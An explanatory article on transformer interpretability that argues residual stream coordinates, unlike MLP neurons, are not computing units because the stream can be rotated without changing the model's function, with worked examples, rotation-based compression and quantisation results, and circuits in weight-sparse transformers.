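# Why residual stream coordinates are not neurons

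## How transformer layers read from and write to the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream for each piece of its input text. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output back to it. The vector has a fixed length, which is 768 entries in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and tens of thousands in some large models. Software stores the entries in a fixed order, and each numbered entry, such as entry 12, is a coordinate.

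The residual stream matters most to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from a network's weights and internal values how it produces its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) argues that the stream only carries information between the parts of the network that compute. If so, its coordinates are a different kind of thing from the neurons inside those parts. The argument depends on what each of a transformer's few parts does to the stream.

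### The parts of a transformer

A language model first cuts text into **tokens**, words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of (typically) 50,000 or more. The **embedding** matrix $W_E$ holds one column of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in the stream. The column for the token at position $i$ is the stream's starting value there:

$$x_i = W_E\, t_i$$

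Here $t_i$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the position. Many newer models handle position inside the attention heads instead, so the stream starts with no position information.

**Attention heads** move information from one token to another. A head computes, for the token at position $i$,

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

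The matrix $W_V$ maps the stream vector of an earlier token $j$ to a short vector, often of 64 or 128 entries, and $W_O$ maps the result back to $d$ entries. The weights $A_{ij}$ set how much each earlier token contributes. To compute them, the head uses two more matrices to produce a "query" $W_Q x_i$ and a "key" $W_K x_j$. It takes their dot product, divides it by the square root of the number of entries in the short vector, and applies softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one.

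An **MLP layer** (for multi-layer perceptron, also "feed-forward network") works on each token separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

The activation function $g$ acts on each entry of $W_{\text{in}}x$ separately. The simplest choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer's hidden vector is $g(W_{\text{in}}x)$, and each of its entries is a **neuron**. Each neuron has one reading vector, its row of $W_{\text{in}}$, and one writing vector, its column of $W_{\text{out}}$. The layer's output is the sum of the writing vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's value.

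Most recent models use a gated version of this layer, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced to the transformer. In the commonest form, SwiGLU, the value of a neuron is a product:

$$n = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. A gated neuron has two reading vectors and one writing vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the neuron's value can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so the same neuron can add its writing vector in one context and subtract it in another. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up these layers, describes gated units as having largely replaced plain ones and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use SwiGLU. Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, have many small MLPs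 in a layer and run only a few of them for each token.

**Normalisation** keeps the numbers in a workable range. The usual form, LayerNorm, takes the stream vector on its way into a head or an MLP layer and computes

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ hold one learned number per coordinate. Llama models use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square.

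The last step is the **unembedding**, in which a matrix $W_U$ maps the final stream vector $x$ to one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary: $\text{logits} = W_U\, x$. Softmax then converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

### One token through one layer

After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a good model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The model predicts the next word from the stream at "cabinet", the last token, but the information that the subject is plural comes from "keys". Suppose, with invented numbers and a small model to keep the arithmetic simple, that the stream has three coordinates and the layer has one attention head, two ReLU neurons and no normalisation. The stream starts as (1, 0, 2) at "cabinet" and (0, 3, 1) at "keys", and the head puts all its attention on "keys".

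| Step | Arithmetic | Stream at "cabinet" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The head reads from "keys" | (0, 1, −1) · (0, 3, 1) = 2 | (1, 0, 2) |
| The head writes to "cabinet" | add 2 × (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 2) |
| Neuron 1 reads | (1, 1, −1) · (3, 2, 2) = 3; ReLU gives 3 | (3, 2, 2) |
| Neuron 2 reads | (−1, 0, 1) · (3, 2, 2) = −1; ReLU gives 0 | (3, 2, 2) |
| The MLP layer writes | add 3 × (0, 1, −1), and nothing for neuron 2 | (3, 5, −1) |

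A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, which leaves the stream unchanged. In this example the matrix has a single row, so the product is a dot product. A layer writes to the stream by adding to it. The only step in the table that is neither a read nor a write is the ReLU, which acts on the two neuron values inside the MLP layer. In a real attention layer, the softmax inside each head is another such step.

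Real layers do the same with bigger matrices. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. Most software adds them implicitly, by stacking the short vectors from all the heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that splitting this matrix into one block per head, applying each block to its head's vector and adding the outputs gives exactly the same result.

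Normalisation makes a read more complicated than a matrix product, but most of it can be merged into the weights that follow. This includes $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the subtraction of the mean, which is a linear operation. The remaining step divides the vector by $\sigma$, a single number for each token at each read, so it changes the vector's length but not its direction.

### The stream as a running sum

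Since every write is an addition, the stream after the last layer $L$ is the embedding plus everything that the heads and MLP layers have put out along the way:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} \text{head}_{l,h} + \text{MLP}_l\Big)$$

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, stresses that this identity is exact, so whatever a component reads at layer 20 is the sum of contributions from named components before it. The output can be broken down in the same way. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain that multiplying each term of the sum by $W_U$ gives the amount by which each head and each MLP layer directly raised or lowered the score of a given word (holding $\sigma$ fixed in the final normalisation, if the model has one). The formula assumes that normalisation acts on the copy a layer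 reads. Early transformers normalised after each addition, so their residual stream is not a plain sum.

The short note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects to calling the stream "linear" and argues that additive updates are a weaker property. The table above supports this. Without the head's write, the MLP layer reads (1, 0, 2) instead of (3, 2, 2). Neuron 1 then computes −1 and stops writing, while neuron 2 computes 1 and starts to write. The sum correctly describes what the stream holds, but deleting one term can change later terms, so the model may not behave as if only the deleted term were missing.

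### The communication channel view

Elhage and colleagues call the stream a "communication channel" because layers have to go through it to pass anything to one another and it does no processing of its own. It only keeps a running total of what the layers have put in. In the small example, the plural information got from "keys" to neuron 1 because the head added a vector to the stream at "cabinet" and the neuron's reading vector picked it up. The vector did not change between the write and the read.

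Residual networks for image recognition (ResNets), which are older than transformers, also add each layer's output to a running total. Unlike transformers, they apply non-linear activation functions to the total itself or each time a layer reads it.

Earlier work on transformers often called residual stream vectors "embeddings", whatever the layer. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), a paper on making models refuse harmful requests, still uses "hidden state" for the stream vector that enters a layer. Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream" because it draws attention to how layer outputs are added together, and because "embedding" suggests a representation of the token at that position, whereas part of the stream often holds information about other tokens. The plural marker at "cabinet" would be an example, since the cabinet is singular.

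### Bandwidth and the bottleneck

A layer's output stays in the residual stream for all later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it by writing the opposite vector. Elhage and colleagues therefore compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth, and they expected them to be in very high demand. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 MLP neurons per coordinate (25 × 4) have written to the stream, and about 100 more per coordinate will read from it in the second half. Attention heads also read from and write to the stream, which adds to the demand.

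The hundredfold figure applies to plain MLP layers. A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the parameter count equal. At that ratio, the figure for the middle of a 50-layer model is still about 67. In GPT-2 small, which has plain layers, 36,864 neurons share 768 coordinates. Wang counted about 630 million pairs of components in that model (heads, neurons and embedding matrices) in which one could in principle write something that the other reads.

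Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a bottleneck activation, meaning a small vector through which two larger ones have to communicate, and they expected such vectors to be unusually hard to interpret. They found that in models with a large $d$, the token embeddings and the unembedding mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the rest for layers to pass information to each other. Each head uses only a small subspace, so two heads can easily write to parts of the space that do not overlap. But the 144 heads in GPT-2 small cannot all avoid overlapping, because 768 dimensions hold only twelve separate subspaces of 64 dimensions each.

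The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describes how a model might fit more features into the stream than the stream has coordinates. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "plural subject". If the model represents each feature by a direction in the stream, $d$ dimensions have room for only $d$ features at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. If a model uses those directions, each feature slightly disturbs the readings of others, which does little harm as long as few features are present at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A model can store two yes-or-no features in one number by adding 1 for the first and subtracting 1 for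 the second. A ReLU applied to the number recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second. The scheme fails only when both features are present and cancel, which happens once in ten thousand inputs if the features are independent and each occurs once in a hundred. Small trained networks do learn arrangements of this sort. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, where neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common but can arise for other reasons.

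### Two lists of numbers

For each token, a transformer produces a residual stream vector and, in every layer, a hidden vector. In GPT-2 small, the stream vector has 768 entries and each hidden vector has 3,072. Only the hidden vector's entries count as neurons, although a programmer can inspect both kinds of entry in the same way, for example by recording coordinate 138 of the stream or neuron 138 of layer 5 over a million words of text and looking for whatever makes the number large. Elhage and colleagues argued that it makes little sense to look at the "neurons" of the residual stream, because one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior.

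## Deciding whether a coordinate is a computing unit

Every vector in a transformer has coordinates, whether or not the model's computation depends on them. One way to test for this dependence is to change the axes, adjust the weights on either side to match, and check whether the model still computes the same function. If it does under every rotation, no single coordinate is a unit of the computation, because the model works equally well with different axes. If only changes that keep the axes in place preserve the function, the coordinates are units.

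### Rotating the residual stream

A rotation is a matrix $R$ with $R^\top R = I$, which keeps all lengths and angles. (This definition also lets in reflections, which behave the same way here.) To rotate the stream, replace $x$ with $x' = Rx$ at every token and every layer, and change the weights as follows:

$$W_{\text{read}}' = W_{\text{read}}\,R^\top \qquad\qquad W_{\text{write}}' = R\,W_{\text{write}}$$

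$W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_U$ read from the residual stream, as does the gate matrix if there is one. $W_E$, $W_O$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ write to it. Any position vectors or biases that the model adds to the stream also have to be multiplied by $R$.

Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, every read gives the same result as before:

$$W_{\text{read}}'\,x' = W_{\text{read}}\,R^\top R\,x = W_{\text{read}}\,x$$

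Each neuron therefore receives the same input, each head computes the same queries, keys and values, and the nonlinear steps inside the layer produce the same values $n$. Where the layer used to write $W_{\text{write}}\,n$, it now writes $R\,W_{\text{write}}\,n$, so the new running sum is

$$Rx + R\,W_{\text{write}}\,n = R\,(x + W_{\text{write}}\,n)$$

This is the original running sum, rotated by $R$. Since the stream starts at $R\,W_E\,t$, it equals the rotated original after every layer. The unembedding then cancels the rotation and gives the original logits.

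With two coordinates, it is easy to follow the numbers. Let

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and let the stream be $x = (3, 4)$. Then $Rx = (5, 0)$. A neuron with reading vector (1, 0) receives 3 from the original stream. Its reading vector in the rotated model is (0.6, −0.8), and 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 0 is again 3. If the neuron's writing vector is (0, 1), it adds (0, 3) to the original stream, which becomes (3, 7). In the rotated model it adds 3 × (0.8, 0.6) to (5, 0), which gives (7.4, 1.8), and this is exactly $R$ times (3, 7). A researcher who recorded coordinate 2 before the write would have found a 4 in one model and a 0 in the other, although the two models always give the same output.

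The rotation has to be the same at every layer because the stream is a running sum, and vectors only add correctly if they use the same axes. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, describes this as a global symmetry that couples all the matrices touching the stream, and notes that researchers have studied it less than the symmetries inside single attention layers. So coordinate 12 is the same axis at layer 3 and layer 9, but that axis is one choice from a continuous range. In GPT-2 small, a rotation of the 768 axes has 294,528 adjustable angles.

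Even the number of coordinates can change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that $R$ can be a tall rectangular matrix whose columns have length one and are perpendicular to one another. Then $R^\top R = I$ still holds, so the same function can run in a wider stream, where every original coordinate is a mixture of the new ones.

### Rotating the neurons

The same procedure fails on the hidden vector of an MLP layer. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the inputs (3, −4). ReLU turns these into (3, 0), and rotating the result with the matrix above gives (1.8, −2.4). Rotating the inputs first gives (−1.4, −4.8), which ReLU turns into (0, 0).

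The original layer writes three times the first neuron's writing vector, but the rotated layer's hidden vector is all zeros, so the rotated layer writes zero whatever $W_{\text{out}}$ is.

The failure is general. Suppose that a new neuron takes a mixture $az_1 + bz_2$ of two old inputs, and that a matrix after the activation function $g$ is supposed to undo the mixing. Then, for all values of $z_1$ and $z_2$,

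$$g(az_1 + bz_2) = c\,g(z_1) + d\,g(z_2)$$

The right-hand side is a function of $z_1$ plus a function of $z_2$, so differentiating it by one and then by the other gives zero. On the left, the same step gives $ab\,g''(az_1 + bz_2)$. This is zero everywhere only if $a$ or $b$ is zero, meaning that there was no mixing, or if $g$ is a straight line. (ReLU has a kink where other functions curve, and the kink has the same effect.)

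In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible matrices can be applied before various activation functions and cancelled afterwards. With the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, this works only for matrices that reorder the neurons. With ReLU, each neuron can also be scaled by its own positive factor, because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, and halving the neuron's writing vector cancels the change. With the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, every invertible matrix works. The same is true of a residual stream without normalisation, because no function is applied to the vector between a write and a read.

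For the gated neurons in most recent models, one can multiply the reading vector that does not pass through Swish by any nonzero number, even a negative one, and divide the writing vector by the same number without changing the model's output. The sign of a gated neuron's value is therefore a convention, but one still cannot mix two neurons with different gates.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a small image classifier with an accuracy of about 87%. They applied a matrix to the inputs of one layer's activation function, froze the network up to that point and trained the remaining layers for another 50 epochs to measure how much accuracy the network recovered. A random rotation reduced the final accuracy significantly more than a random reordering with positive scaling did. The later layers can fully undo the reordering and scaling, but after a rotation they can only adapt to the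 information that remains after the activation function.

Axes that stand out in this way form a **privileged basis**. Elhage and colleagues use the term when part of the architecture, such as a sparse activation function, encourages features to align with the coordinates. Training can also make some axes stand out, so the term now covers any set of axes that the architecture or training treats differently from others. The rotation test detects only the architecture's effect.

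### What normalisation changes

The derivation above left out normalisation, whose per-coordinate gains $\gamma$ and mean subtraction seem at first sight to depend on the coordinates. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a paper on shrinking language models, separate these operations from the one that is truly nonlinear. In the notation used so far, their formula is

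$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\;\gamma \odot \frac{Mx}{\lVert Mx \rVert} + \beta, \qquad M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the length of a vector. Multiplying by $M$ subtracts the mean of the entries from each entry.

The gains $\gamma$ and the constant $\sqrt{d}$ can be absorbed into the next matrix that reads the stream, which becomes $\sqrt{d}\,W_{\text{read}}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$, and the offset $\beta$ becomes a bias, $W_{\text{read}}\,\beta$. The mean subtraction can move back to the writes because $M$ is linear, so subtracting the mean of the running sum is the same as subtracting each term's own mean. One can therefore replace each $W_{\text{write}}$ with $M\,W_{\text{write}}$ and treat the biases likewise. The stream then always has a mean of zero, and no layer needs to subtract it. In the original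 model, mean subtraction removes the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which weights every coordinate equally and so favours none.

What remains is division by length. A rotation leaves lengths alone, so

$$\frac{Rx}{\lVert Rx \rVert} = R\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

and the earlier derivation goes through with $x / \lVert x \rVert$ in place of $x$. The order of the steps matters. If the gains are still separate when the rotation takes place, coordinate 12's gain will multiply a mixture of many old coordinates. *ConQuR* (2026), which uses rotations for compression, therefore merges the gains into the weights first, after which the weights can absorb a rotation exactly.

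Without normalisation, any invertible matrix $S$ could replace $R$, with $S^{-1}$ replacing $R^\top$. Dividing by length rules out most of these matrices. For example, if $S$ doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second, it maps (3, 4), which has length 5, to (6, 4), which has length about 7.2. Normalising (6, 4) and then halving the first coordinate gives a vector with the right direction but only 0.69 times the right length. For (4, 3), which also has length 5, the factor is 0.59. The error differs from token to token, so no fixed change to the weights can correct it.

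*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which studies how much of a commercial model's weights an outsider can recover, has the same restriction. Its argument that some weights cannot be determined works with any invertible matrix until normalisation is included, after which the matrix must be orthogonal. The restriction makes little difference to the question about coordinates, since rotations alone can turn any axis into any other direction.

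### Every vector in the model

The table below gives the result for each kind of vector in a transformer, next to the classification that Elhage and colleagues published in 2021.

| Vector | What acts on its entries | Changes of axes that preserve the function | Privileged basis according to Elhage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens and output logits | The vocabulary; softmax on the logits | Renumbering the vocabulary | Yes |
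| Attention pattern | Softmax over token positions | None, as each entry belongs to a position | Yes |
| MLP hidden vector | The activation function | Reordering; for ReLU, also positive scaling | Yes |
| Queries and keys, no rotary positions | Only their dot product | Any invertible map, reversed on the other side | No |
| Queries and keys, rotary positions | A turn of each coordinate pair | Rotation and scaling within each pair | Not covered |
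| Values | Only weighted sums | Any invertible map | No |
| Residual stream | Division by length | Any rotation | No |

Each entry in an input token's one-hot vector stands for a particular vocabulary item, so its meaning comes from outside the model. This is true even though $W_E$, the only matrix that reads the vector, could absorb a rotation. The logits follow the same vocabulary numbering, and softmax also acts on them.

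An attention head uses queries and keys only to compute dot products. If we multiply all queries by an invertible matrix $U$ and all keys by the transpose of $U^{-1}$, every dot product stays the same, and so does the attention pattern. Similarly, we can multiply $W_V$ by an invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse without changing the head's output.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Llama and Qwen models use, removes most of the freedom in the queries and keys. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. A matrix that mixes pairs with different speeds no longer cancels out in the dot product. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, except in rare special cases, the only freedom left in a head's queries and keys is to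 rotate and scale within each pair. In a head with 128 query entries, the architecture therefore fixes 64 planes but not the axes within them. Elhage and colleagues' "no" for queries and keys is correct for the models they studied, which encode position differently, but it needs this amendment for most current models. The values and the residual stream keep their freedom under RoPE.

*Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reaches the same result for attention heads and checks it on GPT-2 models, which have no rotary encoding, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Changes of axes that the theory allows preserved the models' outputs to machine precision, while other changes produced large errors.

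The axes inside a head are mostly arbitrary, but the head itself is not, because each head has its own softmax. One can renumber the heads in a layer but not blend two of them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which compares different networks that solve the same task, therefore matches heads by their attention patterns and outputs and ignores their internal coordinates. It treats the axes of the MLP layers as privileged and explains why no comparable theorem holds for the stored coordinates of the residual stream.

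In line with this classification, Elhage and colleagues object to "neurons" in queries, keys and values as well as in the residual stream. They add that one can still study such vectors in other ways, as researchers had long done with word embeddings.

### Rotating a trained model

The algebra assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested that rounding might make a model's stored axes work better than rotated ones. Adding large and small floating-point numbers loses precision, so keeping features of different sizes in different coordinates could help. A rotation would then mix those features and worsen the model's performance.

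Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this directly in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, while investigating why some stream coordinates hold unusually large values. They trained a model with about 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. They modified its LayerNorm to omit mean subtraction and use a single learned scale for all coordinates, so that nothing in the forward pass depended on the axes. They then generated random rotations and multiplied each one into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream.

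The original model had a test loss of about 3.02 nats, equivalent on average to the uncertainty of choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens. The rotations tended to increase the loss slightly, but by much less than it varies between models trained from different random initial weights. The researchers concluded that the model was "genuinely rotation-invariant", even with rounding.

The paper's introduction extends the invariance to any full-rank linear map, but the experiment used rotations, and the doubling example shows that the broader claim is exact only in a model without normalisation. The experiment also tested only the running of a finished model, so it doesn't show whether rounding or anything else makes some axes special during training.

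### Rotation in model compression

*SliceGPT*, by Ashkboos and colleagues, later applied the same invariance, which it calls "computational invariance", to much larger models. It deletes part of the stream so that the models take less computation to run. The method runs sample text through a model, finds the directions in which the stream vectors are largest on average, and rotates the stream so that these directions become its coordinates. It then removes the coordinates with the smallest values, together with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. With 25% of the coordinates removed, the 66-billion-parameter model OPT 66B kept 99% of its average accuracy on a set of standard tasks, and Llama 2 70B kept 96%.

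SliceGPT also describes an initial plan to compare its method with deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norm, without a rotation. Perplexity (the "20 equally likely tokens" in the example above) rose into the thousands after just a few columns were removed, whereas slicing Llama 2 70B by 25% with the rotation raised it from 3.32 to 4.60. The paper does not analyse the failure, but it is what one would expect if each stored coordinate carries a share of many important directions.

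The important directions turned out to differ between layers, so *SliceGPT* uses a separate rotation for each layer. The terms of a running sum must share the same axes, so an extra matrix between layers, $Q_{l+1}^\top Q_l$ in column notation, converts the stream from one layer's axes to the next layer's.

Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, improve the choice of directions to remove. A direction with small values can still have a large effect on the output, so they also measure how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction. At a 30% pruning rate on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, perplexity rose from 11.76 to 30.14 with their method and to 57.17 with *SliceGPT*.

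Rotation is even more common in quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. A group of numbers usually shares one scale, so a single very large value makes the rounding coarser for all the others. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the stream with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign. This spreads a large value in one coordinate evenly over all of them. With weights and activations cut to 4 bits, Llama 2 70B kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tasks.

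*QuaRot* also shows a practical difference between the stream and the neurons. It merges the stream's rotation into the weights in advance, so the rotation adds no computation when the model runs. The hidden vector of an MLP layer also has large values, and rotating it before quantisation would help, but $W_{\text{in}}$ cannot absorb that rotation because the activation function comes between them. The rotation has to be computed for every token after the activation function, and only the reverse rotation can be merged into $W_{\text{out}}$ in advance. The nonlinearity therefore still acts on the original axes. Queries and keys in a model with rotary positions also need run-time rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) leaves out the rotations that could be merged into the query and key weights, because rotating separate pairs of coordinates offers too few parameters to reduce the large values by much.

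These run-time rotations can substantially improve a quantized model's accuracy. *SpinQuant* (2024) learns its rotations instead of drawing them at random. On a 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights and activations, it averaged 61.0% accuracy with only the rotations that merge into the weights, and 71.0% with Hadamard rotations added at run time.

Newer methods still divide the work this way. *PrismQuant* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) merges one rotation into the embedding, the unembedding and all the weights that read from or write to the residual stream, and computes part of another in each MLP layer as the model runs. Its 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B averaged 72.46% on a set of standard tasks, 0.22 percentage points below the full-precision model. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 200 works, reports that most competitive research methods for 4-bit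 models now begin with a rotation or a similar transformation. Some developers have published rotated versions of their own models, but the leading mixture-of-experts models of 2025 and 2026 store their 4-bit weights without any such transformation.

If coordinate 138 of a model's residual stream responds to legal language, coordinate 138 in a rotated version of the model will respond to something else, even though the two versions give the same answers apart from rounding. A finding about neuron 138 of layer 5 would still hold in the rotated version, because rotating the stream doesn't change any neuron's value.

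### Three questions in one word

When researchers call a number in a network a "neuron", they may mean that it is a computing unit (the network computes something at that point), that it is statistically special (it behaves differently from its neighbours), or that it is interpretable (it responds to something a person can name). These are separate properties, and the rotation argument applies only to the first. MLP neurons are computing units, but residual stream coordinates in a standard transformer are not.

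A number can be a computing unit without being interpretable. Elhage and colleagues expected the activation function to encourage features to line up with MLP neurons, but had little success working out what the neurons in their language models did. The exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

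Conversely, a stream coordinate can be statistically special without being a computing unit. The unusually large values that led Elhage, Lasenby and Olah to rotate their model occur in particular coordinates, and *QuaRot* can spread them out without changing what the model computes. A rotation preserves a model's function but not every property of its weights. For example, if a model's designers forced most of its weights to be zero, a rotation would make the zeros nonzero, and the model would lose any simplicity that came from each coordinate having few connections.

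Interpretability seems to be connected with computation, at least in image models. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units in a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, matched a human concept before and after rotating the axes. This network applies a ReLU to its running total, and the share of interpretable units fell as the axes moved away from the original ones. Rotation did not reduce the share in a modified ResNet-50 or in the newer ConvNeXt, neither of which has an activation function at that point. A transformer's residual stream also has no activation function applied to its running total, so one might expect its coordinates to be no easier to interpret than random directions. The algebra does not guarantee this prediction about trained language models.

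## Checking for designs that give coordinates a role of their own

The rotation argument applies to a standard transformer, where the only operations on the stream are matrix multiplication, addition and division by length. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a linear stream is very unusual among neural networks, and that even ResNets lack one. Some recent language models also depart from the standard design, so whether a given coordinate has a role of its own depends on the model.

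### Image networks with a nonlinear stream

A ResNet keeps a vector for each position in an image, and researchers call its coordinates channels. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) compares two versions of the design. Without normalisation, they are

$$x_{l+1} = \text{ReLU}\big(x_l + F_l(x_l)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l\big(\text{ReLU}(x_l)\big)$$

where $F_l$ is the block of layers that computes the update.

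The first version of ResNet applies ReLU to the running total. If a channel holds 3, a block can clear it by adding −3 or any lower number, because ReLU turns a negative total into zero, whereas a transformer layer would have to add exactly −3. In the second version, the total is a plain sum, but every block applies ReLU to each channel when it reads the total. In both versions, two channels can't be mixed, for the same algebraic reason that two MLP neurons can't, so ResNet channels are computing units.

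It therefore makes sense to study the channels one at a time, as *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024) does. At the output of one early block, channel 25 keeps its input, channel 38 replaces its input with what the block computed, and channel 19 mixes the two.

### Weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes small language models from OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. The models resemble GPT-2, are trained on Python code, and usually have 8 layers and 2,048 stream coordinates, which the paper calls "residual channels". After every training step, the training program keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights and reduces the number it keeps over the first half of training.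 In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

In a model with sparse weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them. A random rotation would remove this sparsity, because a neuron that read from two channels would then read from all 2,048. In general, the zeros survive only if the rotation does nothing more than reorder the channels and flip their signs.

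These models also fail the rotation test itself, because each layer reads the stream through a function called AbsTopK, which keeps the quarter of the entries furthest from zero and sets the others to zero. The same function is applied to each layer's output before the addition. Suppose the stream is (3, 1) and AbsTopK keeps one entry. Applying AbsTopK first gives (3, 0), which the rotation from the earlier example turns into (1.8, −2.4). Rotating first gives (2.6, −1.8), which AbsTopK turns into (2.6, 0). The stored total is still a plain sum, as in the second kind of ResNet, but the reads and writes depend on the axes.

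### A channel that tracks list depth

Gao and colleagues use a circuit, a small set of nodes joined by edges, to explain a model's behaviour on a task. A node is one neuron, one entry of a query, key or value, or one residual channel at the point where a particular layer reads it or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit, a program learns which nodes it can freeze at their average values while the model still performs the task.

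One of the tasks is to close a Python list with "]" or, if the list is nested, with "]]". The embedding of the opening bracket writes to channels 759, 826 and 1711. In layer 2, one entry of an attention head's value vector adds up these channels, so it responds to opening brackets. The head attends almost equally to all earlier tokens, so it averages this entry over them and writes the result to channel 1249. The size of this number indicates how deeply the list is nested. A head in layer 4 reads it as part of its query, and the softmax acts as a threshold, so this head writes a positive value to channel 1079 only inside nested lists. That value raises the score of "]]".

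This account predicts specific mistakes. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1. Two brackets then average 0.2 in a context of 10 tokens but only 0.04 in a context of 50, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in the shorter context. The full model does start to close long nested lists with a single bracket, and the errors follow the falling value of channel 1249. The researchers also made it close a flat list with "]]" by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment above the list.

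The circuit is slightly more complicated than this description. A head in layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, apparently to amplify the value from layer 2. The researchers removed that write and rescaled the layer 2 write to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, so they probably take part in other computations too.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) shows another circuit, which picks the correct closing quote using five residual channels, two neurons and one attention head. Layer 10 writes a positive value to channel 83 inside double-quoted strings, a negative value inside single-quoted ones and a value near zero elsewhere. This pattern holds across ordinary training text, although the researchers say they picked a clean example and not all nodes look like this.

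### Costs and follow-up studies

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this gap comes from hardware. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion elsewhere. Scattered weights cannot make good use of the faster units. At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Barez and colleagues still listed the extra computation and the limit on size as open problems in November 2026.

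The OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their residual streams. They changed a single channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotes, then translated the change into the ordinary model's stream, where it becomes a change along a direction that can involve any number of coordinates. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. So one channel in a sparse model may correspond to a direction in an ordinary one.

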